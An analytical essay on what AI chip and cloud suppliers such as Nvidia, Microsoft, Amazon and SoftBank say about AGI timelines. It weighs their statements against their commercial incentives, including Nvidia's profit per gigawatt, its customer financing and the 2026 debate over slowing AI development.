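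Nadella's alternative was reliability in one field at a time. He borrowed the researcher Andrej Karpathy's description of AI as "jagged", excellent at some things and brittle at others, and said that progress meant going from 99% reliability to 99.9% and then 99.99%. These small gains matter a great deal in long tasks. If a task has 100 steps, any single error ruins it, and errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about 37% of such tasks. At 99.9% it will complete about 90%, and at 99.99% about 99%. Nadella's test case was programming, where he asked whether people could trust an agent's code as they trust the output of a compiler, the tool that translates programs into machine instructions.

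Unlike the growth test, this one measures what AI can do, and engineers can run it without waiting for economic statistics. It has no target date and covers only one field. In the same interview, he forecast that the technology industry would grow from 4–5% of the world economy to 10–15% within a decade. If the world economy grew 3% a year, a rise from 5% to 15% would require the industry to grow about 15% a year.

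Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Nadella again in November 2025 (Patel, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*), together with Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, after a tour of a new Microsoft data centre. Dylan Patel asked why Nadella sounded so different from people who say "AGI is coming". Nadella said that AI might be the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution, but that it was "still early innings" and some of the remaining work would need "real science breakthroughs". He preferred to view AI as a tool. The interview's title might lead a reader to expect a timeline, but these answers don't include one.

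Dwarkesh Patel then described a machine that could do Nadella's job, arriving in "five years, ten years, twenty years". Nadella did not choose among these timelines. He said the Industrial Revolution took about 70 years to show up in economic growth, and that a change that once took 70 or even 150 years might now take 20 or 25. He hoped to see 200 years of industrial change in 20, "if we're lucky".

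These are his most specific dates for AI's effect on the economy, and they point to the late 2040s. The hope for 200 years in 20 is roughly consistent with his growth test. An economy that grew 1% a year for two centuries would have to grow about 10.5% a year to expand as much in two decades. But he says "may", "love to" and "if we're lucky", which makes this an aspiration. It also concerns how fast companies put AI to use, so AGI could come at almost any point during that period.

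### From a condition on the boom to "AGI-pilled"

In a blog post looking ahead to 2026, Nadella wrote that people were beginning to distinguish "spectacle" from "substance" in AI. According to Business Chief's *Why Satya Nadella Wants a Rethink on How We Discuss AI*, he expected real-world results to count for more than raw capability.

Nadella talked about economic growth again in July 2026, this time as a condition for the AI boom to succeed. On CNN, Fareed Zakaria asked him whether AI was in a bubble that had begun to deflate. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he did not deny it. He said that AI would raise productivity, but that the gains had to produce "very broad-based economic growth", and that otherwise "we're not going to have this movie end well".

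In February 2025, he used growth to test whether AI deserved the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. By July 2026, he was describing growth as a condition for the investment boom to end well, and he named no rate. A boom could presumably end well with growth far below 10%, so the CNN answer shouldn't count as a repeat of the earlier test. It does commit him to the view that the AI industry's own sales are not enough.

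He had also begun to talk about superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people. In September 2026 he said that any pursuit of it must "help humanity" and that it must stay under human control, according to *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026). When Semafor's Reed Albergotti raised the renaming of AI as "SI" in an interview on 21 October, Nadella replied that the president of the United States had named it and that it was "as good a name as anything". The headline of Quasim (2026), *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks*, makes it sound as if he had argued for the term, but he mostly declined to argue. He accepted the label without claiming that existing AI is smarter than people.

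He said in that interview that the scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as developers use more computing and data, had worked better than he would "have ever imagined in 2018". He called them an empirical finding, like Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He also said that alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people want, "seems elusive". His praise for scaling helps his company because it sells computing, but his doubts about alignment are awkward because it also sells AI agents.

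The "AGI-pilled" remark came the next month, at a roundtable with reporters after Nadella's keynote at Ignite, a Microsoft conference. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) reproduces much of The Verge's report. Another journalist had asked about Anthropic's new office products, which compete with Microsoft's, and The Verge's reporter then asked how he was thinking about AI. Nadella said he was AGI-pilled "at an economy level", and in the same sentence asked how AGI would change the organisation of the political economy, which is a question about who would own and earn what.

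He worried that a single AI model might learn from everything it saw and take over one industry after another, until there was in effect only one firm. He asked what would become of companies if "all of human capital collapses into token capital", meaning roughly that AI output replaces the value of what workers know. He said that if there were "only capital" and "no labor", no politician in a democracy could win an election. He didn't think current models were conscious.

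Nadella had said much of this before. In the February 2025 transcript, he said that democracies could not function with a return on capital and "no return on labor". He thought this would hold AI back, because society would not permit the deployment of systems that had that effect. He also didn't see a winner-take-all market for AI models, because business customers insist on several suppliers and open-source models would keep closed ones in check. By November 2026 he was describing the one-firm economy as a danger serious enough to organise politics around. His view of the risk had changed considerably, although his examples were conditional ("if intelligence has network effects") and he gave no date. He was also describing a world dominated by a rival, and told the reporter, "You are also going to somehow be some affiliate of Anthropic."

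Three weeks later Nadella published an essay on LinkedIn called "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence". The first frontier is building more capable AI. *Satya Nadella says AI is already capable enough for much office work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he welcomed the debate about how fast development should go, because people did not yet understand how to scale models while keeping them safe. Most of the essay is about the second frontier, using AI economically. He argued that a company should ask "how much intelligence the task is worth".

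Nadella took the idea from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that each further search for information brings a smaller return. Suppose a correct answer to a routine question is worth $2. A large model is right 99% of the time and costs $1 per attempt, while a small one is right 95% of the time and costs five cents. After costs, the large model yields an average of 98 cents per question and the small one $1.85. If a correct answer were worth $1,000, the large model would yield $989 and the small one about $950. One of Nadella's own examples is a very small program that decides in milliseconds whether a request needs a large model.

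Nadella comes closest in these statements to saying what AI can already do when he claims that it is good enough for much everyday office work. The claim resembles Huang's "for many tasks", but Nadella did not call it AGI. It also implies that customers should often buy less computing per task than they do now, though he has long argued that lower prices lead people to use more in total.

### Andy Jassy's forecasts for Amazon

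In his annual letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, asked whether AI would "really have as much impact as some claim and when". He answered that generative AI would "reinvent virtually every customer experience we know", and listed uses that were saving companies money, such as customer service and translation. He was less direct about when, saying that readers would "increasingly" see AI change coding, search and shopping. In June 2026 he was a little more specific. CNBC-TV18's *AI Will Replace Some Jobs, But Create New Ones Too* (2026) reports that he expected AI to transform virtually every profession over the next decade. He expected it to create new jobs as well as replace old ones, so he was not forecasting that AI would match people at everything.

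Jassy's longest recent discussion was with Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, on a podcast released on 23 October 2026. Two Chinese accounts quote it at length in translation, so they are reliable for his figures but not for his exact words. According to 凤凰网's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026), Jassy said that Amazon's computing capacity was sold out for 2026, almost sold out for 2027 and largely sold for 2028. He also said that AWS's AI business had reached annual revenue of more than $25 billion in its first three years, compared with about $60 million for AWS as a whole at the same age.

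Jassy described demand as a barbell. AI laboratories at one end buy enormous amounts of computing, and companies at the other end use AI to cut costs in areas such as customer service. The ordinary programs that businesses run every day are in the middle, and most do not yet use AI. Jassy expected nearly all of them to make heavy use of inference, the running of trained AI models, within five to seven years (between 2031 and 2033), though inference would first have to become about ten times cheaper.

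That forecast is better than many about AGI because it has a date range, a fairly clear result and a stated obstacle. A survey of business software in 2033 could show it to be wrong. But AI no more capable than today's, if much cheaper, might be enough to fulfil it. Such AI might also be enough to fulfil his $1 trillion forecast for AWS. Bishop (2026) notes in *Andy Jassy’s prediction* that Jassy expects as much revenue from Amazon's stores, a business whose growth hardly depends on AGI.

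According to 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), Jassy also said on the podcast that six engineers using AI had rebuilt the core of Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, in 76 days, a job that would once have taken 40 people a year. That is about 1.25 person-years instead of 40, a 32-fold reduction in labor. The 40 is an estimate, since nobody did the project the old way, and a company that sells AI tools has reason to pick its best example. Still, it is a concrete claim about engineering, and it led Jassy to expect large companies to employ fewer people in conventional roles, whereas Huang had expected Nvidia to employ more engineers.

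When the conversation turned to more extreme possibilities, Jassy said people should not worry only about AI destroying humanity and should worry more about cybersecurity, because AI models can now find many software flaws that people have missed. He gives dates for revenue, business software and changes in professions. He may well have a private view of when AGI will come, but interviewers mostly ask the head of a company like Amazon about capacity and cost.

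### Google and the chipmakers

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, has been more willing to discuss a date. On Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025, he said he expected AGI slightly after 2030, but that progress by then would be so dramatic that the exact definition would not matter. He also used a version of the "jagged" description that Nadella later borrowed. Because Google both develops AI and supplies cloud computing, Pichai was speaking as a developer at least as much as a supplier.

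Chipmakers' best-known long-range forecasts are about their markets, not AGI. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told investors in November 2025 that the market for data-centre chips and systems would reach $1 trillion a year by 2030. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, was also describing demand when he said that almost every AI company works with his firm.

### Masayoshi Son's successive dates

Son founded and runs SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. SoftBank controls Arm, which licenses processor designs to other chip companies, and is a large investor in OpenAI. He therefore gains from AGI expectations both as a supplier and as a shareholder in a model developer. He is also far bolder than the cloud leaders about dates.

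| Occasion | What Son predicted | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank World, October 2023 | AGI, ten times as intelligent as all people combined | 2033 |
| SoftBank World, October 2023 | Superintelligence, 10,000 times as intelligent as people | 2043 |
| SoftBank's shareholder meeting, June 2024 | Superintelligence, 10,000 times as intelligent as people | 2034 |
| Future Investment Initiative, Riyadh, October 2024 | Superintelligence, 10,000 times as intelligent as people | 2035 |
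| White House, January 2025 | AGI | "very, very soon" |

Between October 2023 and June 2024, the predicted date for superintelligence moved nine years earlier. The more familiar problem is the opposite, where a forecast of "within five years" is repeated unchanged as the years pass. Such a large change in eight months suggests that at least one of the two dates was little more than a guess, even though AI improved quickly in that time and forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes.

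Son's definitions are harder to use than his dates. In 2023 he defined AGI as exceeding the whole human race ten times over, which is far more than matching people across a broad range of tasks. Nobody knows how to measure his other threshold, "10,000 times". Such multiples make sense for quantities with a true zero, like length or weight, but not for exam marks or IQ scores. A person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. Even if an AI became overwhelmingly better than people at science, nobody could tell whether it had reached 10,000 times or only 9,000.

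Son's White House statement omits both the multiple and the year. He made it at the launch of Stargate, a plan by SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. As with Huang's post of September 2026, the firmest-sounding version of the claim gave no definition and accompanied an announcement about computing.

### Who gives dates and who avoids them

Suppliers don't share a common AGI timeline. Son and Pichai have both given dates. The closest of these, Son's original 2033 and Pichai's "slightly after 2030", are about two years apart, but Son's AGI would have to be vastly more capable. Huang gave a deadline for passing tests and later declared AGI achieved. Nadella has repeatedly replaced the question of when AGI will arrive with one about growth, reliability or cost. Jassy, whose company spends more on data centres and other long-lived assets than either Microsoft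 or Alphabet, gives dates for sales and software.

An executive can evidently expect a boom in computing without forecasting AGI. Nadella, for example, called AI workloads manna from heaven in the same interview in which he complained of AGI hype. The clearest forecasts in the group, such as Jassy's for business software, would also provide the least evidence about AGI if they came true.

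## Working out what a supplier gains or risks

The strength of an executive's motive to talk up AGI depends on what the company earns from an extra order and what it loses if the customer later fails. Knowing that a supplier profits from AI isn't enough to judge this, because every supplier in the chain does. Nvidia discloses enough for an outsider to roughly estimate both the gain and the loss.

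### The gross profit on a gigawatt

The industry measures AI data centres by the electrical power they can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. On the August 2026 earnings call, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said that Nvidia took in about $18 billion per gigawatt with its Hopper chips, $25 billion with their successor, Grace Blackwell, and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, which had just begun to ship. Colette Kress, the finance chief, gives the same figures in Nvidia's transcript. Huang put the cost of the whole data centre at about $60 billion per gigawatt, so Nvidia would receive about two-thirds of what a customer spends on a Vera Rubin data centre.

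Nvidia's gross margin was 75% at the time. Kress expected it to settle at 72–73% in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, mainly because memory was getting more expensive. Applying 72% and 75% to Huang's figures gives the gross profit on one gigawatt.

| Chip generation | Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt | Gross profit at 72% | Gross profit at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | $18 billion | $13.0 billion | $13.5 billion |
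| Grace Blackwell | $25 billion | $18.0 billion | $18.8 billion |
| Vera Rubin | $40 billion | $28.8 billion | $30.0 billion |

These are estimates, because Nvidia publishes only a company-wide margin. The $40 billion also assumes a customer that buys nearly everything Nvidia offers, including networking equipment and general-purpose processors. A customer that wants only the GPUs would pay less. Nvidia's research and office costs, about $9 billion a quarter, would hardly change with one more order, so most of the gross profit would become profit before tax.

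### An order gained and an order brought forward

Suppose a customer who would never otherwise have built a Vera Rubin data centre comes to believe in AGI and orders one gigawatt. At a margin of 72.5%, Nvidia gains $29 billion in gross profit. If the customer would have placed the same order a year later anyway, Nvidia gains only the use of the money for a year. At an interest rate of 10%, $29 billion a year from now is worth $26.4 billion today, so getting the order a year earlier is worth about $2.6 billion.

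An early start can also bring forward later purchases. If the site runs for 20 years and the customer buys new chips every five years at the same price, the four purchases are worth about $65 billion to Nvidia today, and starting a year earlier adds $5.9 billion. That is still only a fifth of what Nvidia gains from one purchase that would not otherwise have happened.

Nvidia might profit from a delay. If a customer with one gigawatt of power waits a year and buys Vera Rubin instead of Grace Blackwell, Nvidia receives $26.4 billion in today's money rather than $18.1 billion. The risk is that the customer spends the year testing a competitor's chips.

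A statement that raised the chance of a new one-gigawatt order by one percentage point would be worth $290 million to Nvidia on average, and would cost almost nothing to make. But companies that spend $60 billion on a data centre employ their own AI researchers, so few of them probably take their timeline from a chip seller. The calculation shows how much Nvidia could gain from such a statement, but it isn't evidence that any of Huang's statements won an order.

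### When every chip already has a buyer

The calculation also assumes that Nvidia has spare chips to sell. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts implied that demand would double in the next fiscal year, but that Nvidia could supply enough for growth of only about 70%, a figure it has since raised slightly. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. Until then, if another customer who believes in AGI orders chips, Nvidia ships the same number and some customer waits longer.

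Nvidia has an interest in saying this, because buyers who fear a shortage order sooner. But the claim fits the capacity shortages that Amazon and Microsoft report, and Nvidia executives were already saying that "the clouds are sold out" on the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The size of the unmet demand is less certain, because customers who expect rationing may ask for more than they need and can drop those requests once the product is easy to get.

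The shortage makes it unlikely that Huang declared AGI in September 2026 to sell more chips that quarter. He could still have had commercial reasons to encourage the belief.

### What belief can still buy

One of these reasons is to persuade Nvidia's own suppliers to expand. Memory makers and foundries will build more factories if they expect the boom to last. Huang told analysts that he would "need the help of the entire supply chain" to close the gap, and that he had given suppliers the same forecast he was giving investors. During a shortage, convincing a memory maker that the boom will last may help Nvidia more than convincing another customer.

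Belief can also support higher prices. If Nvidia raised the price of a $40 billion, one-gigawatt system by 1% without losing the sale, it would earn another $400 million without supplying more chips, and a customer racing to build AGI would be more likely to pay. Nvidia has arranged price increases for its next fiscal year, but Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, attributes them to rising costs. Nvidia's forecast supports that explanation, because the company expects its margin to fall even after the increases. A falling margin would be unexpected if Nvidia were charging as much as desperate buyers would pay.

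Long commitments are probably worth more to Nvidia than higher prices, because they can outlast the shortage. Huang said customers now have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing. If all of that were Vera Rubin, Nvidia would take in $480 billion, though some of it is older equipment and plans can change. A customer who expects AGI by 2030 has more reason to sign a long contract in 2026, instead of waiting, than one who expects slow progress.

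Some customers want more chips than they can afford. Kress said that the leading AI labs were growing faster than their "balance sheets and credit profiles can support". A lender who expects a lab to build AGI, or at least to earn enormous revenue, may finance a data centre that a more sceptical lender would refuse. In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced plans with six investment firms, including Apollo and BlackRock, to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure, subject to final agreements. The people providing this money may know little about AI, so a famous executive's forecast could influence them more than it would a lab's engineers.

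New kinds of customer are valuable even when they add nothing to this year's sales, because hyperscalers that design their own chips may need Nvidia less in future, while national governments, carmakers and hospitals mostly can't design their own. Kress said that sales for government-backed national AI projects had more than tripled in a year and carmakers had bought $8 billion of equipment for their own sites over the previous 12 months. A government that expects AGI to determine which countries are powerful has a reason to buy computing even if next year's expected revenue wouldn't justify it.

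Nvidia also owns shares in AI companies and other firms. It recorded $23.7 billion in gains on its shareholdings in the six months to July 2026, about 17% of its profit before tax, though not all of that came from AI labs. When investors become more optimistic about AGI and pay more for a lab's shares, Nvidia can report a gain even if its chips are scarce. It would report losses if they became less optimistic and the shares lost value.

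### Who loses if AGI is late

A data centre can earn back its cost from ordinary AI work, so a late AGI need not cause anyone a loss. Losses follow if companies build for demand that depends on AGI and get only ordinary demand. How much a supplier then loses depends mostly on its assets and liabilities.

A chip maker is in the best position, because it collects its money soon after delivery and keeps it even if the chips later stand idle. It would still lose the next order and the value of unsold stock and of any parts it has promised to buy. Nvidia has recently given some large customers with strong credit longer to pay. By July it was waiting an average of 60 days for its money, and customers owed it $63.1 billion, up from $38.5 billion in January. The risk from these bills is modest, because they are due soon and the companies that owe them are mostly rich.

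The cloud company owns the chips, which lose value each year as newer ones come out, while it is still earning back their cost. It may also have leased the building for 15 or 20 years, several times as long as it will want to use its first chips. Contracts that require payment even for unused capacity, such as Anthropic's with Microsoft, pass some of the risk to the developer. But if AI revenue collapsed, the developers with the largest contracts might be unable to pay.

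Neoclouds have the same ageing chips and leases, and many have borrowed heavily to pay for them. Suppose two companies each own a one-gigawatt data centre that cost $60 billion. One paid with its own money, while the other put in $12 billion and borrowed $48 billion. If rents fall and each data centre's value drops to $42 billion, the company without debt loses 30% of its investment. The company with debt loses its entire $12 billion and goes bankrupt, and its lenders are $6 billion short.

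A chip maker has the least to lose from an over-optimistic forecast, at least on the chips it has already sold. A neocloud has more to lose, but its executives won't necessarily speak cautiously, because a company with large debts needs its lenders to stay confident. The executives of the most exposed companies may therefore have the strongest reason to sound certain.

Executives can also end up in court over what they say about demand. In its quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), NVIDIA (2026) describes a lawsuit by investors who bought its shares in 2017 and 2018. They allege that the company misled them about how much GPU demand came from cryptocurrency miners. A judge allowed the case to proceed as a class action in March 2026, and Nvidia considers a loss possible but not probable. The same report names Huang's personal X account as a place where investors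 may find important company information. Huang published his "AGI has arrived" post on that account 11 days after Nvidia filed the report. His undefined claim about AGI would be much harder to disprove than a false statement about orders, which can be checked against sales records, so it probably carried less legal risk.

### How Nvidia took on its customers' risk

Nvidia's position as a chip maker becomes less safe when it helps customers pay, which it does through several forms of supplier financing. The amounts below are from August 2026, and GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* is the source for the cloud agreements.

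| Form of support | Amount | When Nvidia loses money | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in leading AI labs | Nearly $50 billion invested | The labs lose value | NVIDIA |
| Guarantees for OpenAI's site in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | OpenAI defaults on its leases | NVIDIA |
| Guarantees for AI clouds' leases | Up to $3.5 billion | A cloud company defaults | NVIDIA |
| Promises to rent capacity from AI clouds | $29 billion | Nobody else rents it and Nvidia doesn't need it | GfxSpeak |
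| Leases Nvidia plans to hand to other companies | $20 billion | Nobody takes them over | NVIDIA |

The labs include OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia also invested in xAI, now SpaceX's AI business. Kress did not say how the $50 billion was divided.

The SEC filing confirms the widely reported total of $108.5 billion for Nvidia's two kinds of guarantee. Nearly all of it is for a site in Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is to build data centres with 4.25 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI. Nvidia would have to pay if OpenAI defaulted in certain ways. The guarantees cover only defined parts of the rent and power bills. They begin in nine phases as the buildings are finished, and Nvidia's exposure falls over each 20-year lease. The guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating.

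The total has since risen to a maximum of $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026), which takes the figure from a commentary by Kress that Nvidia filed with the SEC. Nvidia did not release its full quarterly report with the commentary, but said the report would follow in "the coming weeks" (Oreskovic, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*, 2026). The $118 billion is the most Nvidia could have to pay, and it had paid none of it by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

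In return for the Ohio guarantees, the site will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia financial results for Q226 FY27* quotes Nvidia's estimate that each generation of chips there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. That agrees with Huang's figure, since 4.25 gigawatts at $40 billion per gigawatt is $170 billion. At a margin of 72.5%, one generation would earn Nvidia between $109 billion and $145 billion in gross profit, which is more than the guarantees could cost it. If OpenAI bought one full set of chips and then defaulted, Nvidia could come out ahead. It would do much worse if OpenAI took on the leases and failed before buying many chips.

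Nvidia expects the first phase to open in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028, just after the period for which it has forecast a shortage. The rent guarantees are useful to Nvidia because they secure a large buyer for a time when chips may be easy to get. It doesn't need them to sell its chips in 2027.

Nvidia's promises to rent capacity help neoclouds borrow. A lender usually wants a data centre to have a long contract with a reliable tenant before it lends. Nvidia instead commits to pay for part of the capacity, which guarantees the neocloud a minimum income. The neocloud can still rent that capacity to other customers who offer more, and Nvidia then receives a share of the revenue above the minimum. Kress described this as getting paid twice, once for the hardware and again from the rent. In a slump, though, many neoclouds would rely on Nvidia's promise at once, and Nvidia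 would be paying rent on chips it had already sold while its sales were falling.

Nvidia earns enough to absorb large losses, but they would probably come at the same time. OpenAI is most likely to default when investors have lost faith in AI, and Nvidia's chip sales and the value of its shareholdings would also fall then. Financing customers therefore gives Nvidia more reason to judge AI's future correctly, because it loses more if the boom fails. It also gives Nvidia more reason to sound optimistic, because its customers' ability to raise money depends on what investors believe.

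### The dispute over circular deals

Critics call these arrangements circular. Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports $10 billion in revenue and about $7.25 billion in gross profit, although no outside customer has paid anything. In effect, Nvidia has exchanged chips that cost about $2.75 billion to make for shares priced at $10 billion, which is an excellent investment if the lab succeeds. If the lab fails, the revenue did not reflect real demand, and investors who valued Nvidia by its sales growth paid too much.

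Kress raised the charge herself on the August call, acknowledging that "some will call this circular financing," but said Nvidia saw it differently. She called the labs "once-in-a-generation companies" with proven technology and fast-rising usage, and said the risk was limited because Nvidia could redeploy the computing to other customers. She also said that Nvidia was not making loans and that independent lenders still judged each neocloud deal on its merits. Huang said his only regret was not having invested more and sooner.

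The best part of this reply is that the labs have real customers, whose money comes from outside the loop, so the deals are not purely circular. Anthropic, for example, took in about twice what it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026. The critics' case gets stronger the more a lab depends on investors' money, rather than customers', to buy chips.

Other parts are weaker. Nvidia can move chips to another customer if one lab fails, but not if demand falls everywhere, which is what worries the critics. The lenders' independence is also limited, because Nvidia guarantees a minimum revenue. Kress said in the same passage that this guarantee "gives lenders the confidence to underwrite the project". She also called the $50 billion invested in labs a small fraction of the free cash flow Nvidia expected over the same period. In the six months to July, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares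 of all kinds. That was 61% of its free cash flow of $69.9 billion, which is more than a small fraction, though some of those shares were in companies other than the labs and Kress may have had a longer period in mind.

The shortage seems to be a better defence for Nvidia. If cash customers are waiting for every chip, Nvidia doesn't need to pay anyone to buy them, and financing a lab's purchase means turning a cash customer away. To help test this, readers can use Kress's forecast that labs supported by Nvidia's balance sheet would contribute roughly a quarter of its business in the next fiscal year.

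If Nvidia's revenue this fiscal year is set at 100, the August figures imply that customers would want 200 next year and Nvidia could supply 170. A quarter of 170 is about 43. Without those purchases, demand would be about 157, and Nvidia would have chips left over. This calculation overstates the effect of the financing, because the labs would surely buy many of the chips without help, and other customers might want more if the labs bought less. But Nvidia can't treat the shortage as wholly separate from its financing, since some customers are in the queue because Nvidia helped them to pay.

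## Comparing a supplier's incentives with a model developer's

Nvidia owns shares in several AI labs, but it earns much more by selling chips to nearly all of them. On the August 2026 earnings call, Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, asked Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, whether open models, which anyone can download and run, were good or bad for the company. Many investors expect such models to slow the growth of labs like OpenAI and Anthropic. Huang replied that Nvidia's chips run both open and closed models. "So long as models succeed, I'm very happy," he said, according to Nvidia's transcript. The head of OpenAI couldn't say that, because OpenAI loses business when customers switch to a competitor's model.

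### One winner or many

A model developer sells access to its own models, while a supplier sells computing that can run any developer's models. Suppose three labs plan to use 10 gigawatts of computing between them, but two fail and the third takes the whole market. The survivor may need all 10 gigawatts to serve its new customers, so a company that supplied all three could sell as much as before.

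Nvidia still has reasons to prefer that many labs succeed and all of them need its chips. A single dominant lab could bargain harder over prices or design its own chips, and OpenAI has already announced one called Jalapeño. On the evening of the earnings call, the television host Jim Cramer asked Huang whether OpenAI's chip bothered him after Nvidia had invested so much in the company. "I'm OK with it, Jim," Huang said, adding that many such projects are cancelled (CNBC transcript, 2026). It would probably be worse for Nvidia if Google's models came to dominate, since Google has its own chips to run them on.

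This also affects how a lab raises money and how Nvidia sells chips. A lab asks investors to bet that it will be among the winners. Nvidia tells customers that they don't have to make that bet, because they can use the same chips for different models, and for both training and running them.

### What each must prove, and what each knows

A model developer has to persuade investors to fund it, talented researchers to join it, and governments to trust it. The belief that AGI is near helps attract investors and researchers, since a large enough payoff can justify years of losses. A supplier has to persuade cloud companies and lenders that a data centre will earn back its cost over several years, and steady growth supports that case better than the sudden arrival of AGI. Someone who buys chips in 2027 and expects AGI in 2028 might reasonably wonder whether AGI will soon design better chips, which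 would make the earlier ones less valuable.

Suppliers and developers also have different private information. An executive at Nvidia knows how much computing each large customer has ordered and when it is due, while an executive at Anthropic knows how its unreleased models perform, which training runs failed, and how fast results are improving. If a lab doubles its order, the cause might be a much better new model, a surge in users of an old one, or fear that a competitor has doubled its own order. The order looks the same to Nvidia in all three cases. Nvidia's staff use rented AI models in their work, and the company may learn more as a shareholder in the labs. A lab's own researchers will normally know about a new ability first, but the people who know most about progress towards AGI also tend to have the most to gain from saying it is close.

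If AGI comes late, a developer may run short of money or lose its lead as open models catch up, while a chip maker mainly risks losing future sales.

A catastrophe that killed everyone would be equally bad for suppliers and developers, but their incentives differ more over smaller disasters and precautions. The developer of a harmful model would face the lawsuits, new laws and resignations, and few people would blame whoever made the chips. Precautions may cost the supplier more. Suppose two competing labs each plan to spend $50 billion on computing for new models next year, then agree to halve that spending. Each lab saves $25 billion and neither falls behind the other, but their suppliers lose $50 billion in sales. During a chip shortage, other customers would buy much of what the labs gave up, so the loss would be smaller or come later.

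### What the incentives predict

A developer has reason to say that AGI is coming soon and that the developer will build it first. It may add that it is the right company to trust with such powerful technology. A supplier has reason to say that AI is useful now, that demand will grow for years, and that it is safe to build AI quickly. It doesn't need to predict when AGI will arrive. A date matters little to customers whose chips already pay for themselves, and the supplier's forecast could turn out to be wrong.

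Much of the record fits a supplier's incentives. When Cramer asked Huang why he expected such fast growth, Huang said that AI was doing productive work, that the labs were generating output at a profit, and that a lack of computing was holding them back. Colette Kress, then finance chief, had also told analysts that the labs' growth was "limited by compute". That diagnosis suits a seller of computing, but the capacity shortages at cloud companies support it.

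Developers have been more willing than suppliers to talk about AGI as an event. In early 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 19,000-word essay arguing that powerful, world-transforming AI could be two years away. Semafor quotes his expectation that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything". OpenAI's president called his company's GPT-6 Astra model the start of the "AGI era". In his essay, Amodei also supported controls on chip exports to China, which hold back Chinese labs that compete with Anthropic but reduce Nvidia's sales. By August 2026 China-based customers accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and its forecast assumed no such sales.

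Huang's own AGI claims fit the theory less well. He gave a five-year deadline three times in 2023 and 2024, when a supplier had no need to give one, and he declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. The theory becomes too flexible if we explain these claims by saying that his early deadlines relied on a modest definition and that "AGI has arrived" is just an extreme way of saying that AI is useful now. It can then explain a supplier who gives a date for AGI, one who calls the milestone senseless and one who declares it reached, so it predicts very little about how suppliers talk about AGI.

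A supplier's incentives are a better guide to what it will avoid saying, such as that customers should wait, that they will need fewer chips, or that AI development should slow down. There are partial exceptions. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2024 that better chips and algorithms would limit the number of new factories, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella has urged customers to use small models where they are good enough. Masayoshi Son has offered more dates than any other supplier, but he is less of an exception than he seems because he also speaks as an investor in OpenAI.

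Among developers, Amodei's case is the hardest to explain by commercial incentives, because a company that hopes to be first doesn't obviously gain by asking everyone to go slower.

### The slowdown debate of September 2026

The debate grew after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Amodei published an essay proposing a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX later endorsed it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). On 14 September US technology shares fell because investors feared that spending on AI would drop, and Nvidia's shares lost 3.4%.

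President Trump phoned Huang that day while Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Trump called the dangers of AI a "hoax" and suggested that the push for a slowdown was political or a Chinese scheme. Huang said Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue, but he also praised Coxon's courage and said organisations should take whistleblowers seriously. He thought the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety.

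Amodei and Huang appeared one after the other the next day at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. 정 (2026), in *AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*, reports their reasons. Amodei admitted he was surprised that AI could progress so fast. He compared the situation to a fault in a car's brakes. He said a company that finds one should first check its own practices and spend more on safety, then the industry should agree on standards, and finally countries should cooperate. This would not mean stopping, he said, because people were so far getting only 5–10% of AI's potential value. Abril (2026), in *Anthropic CEO renews call for AI slowdown as Nvidia’s urges acceleration*, notes that Altman called for more rigorous security measures at the conference.

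Huang agreed that safety was the top priority but called it an engineering problem. He argued that companies could manage the risks with good enough testing facilities, and could decline to release a product they had not shown to be safe. He thought the market already kept companies in check and that no new laws were needed. His advice on speed was "Run as fast as you can," which Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes from The Guardian.

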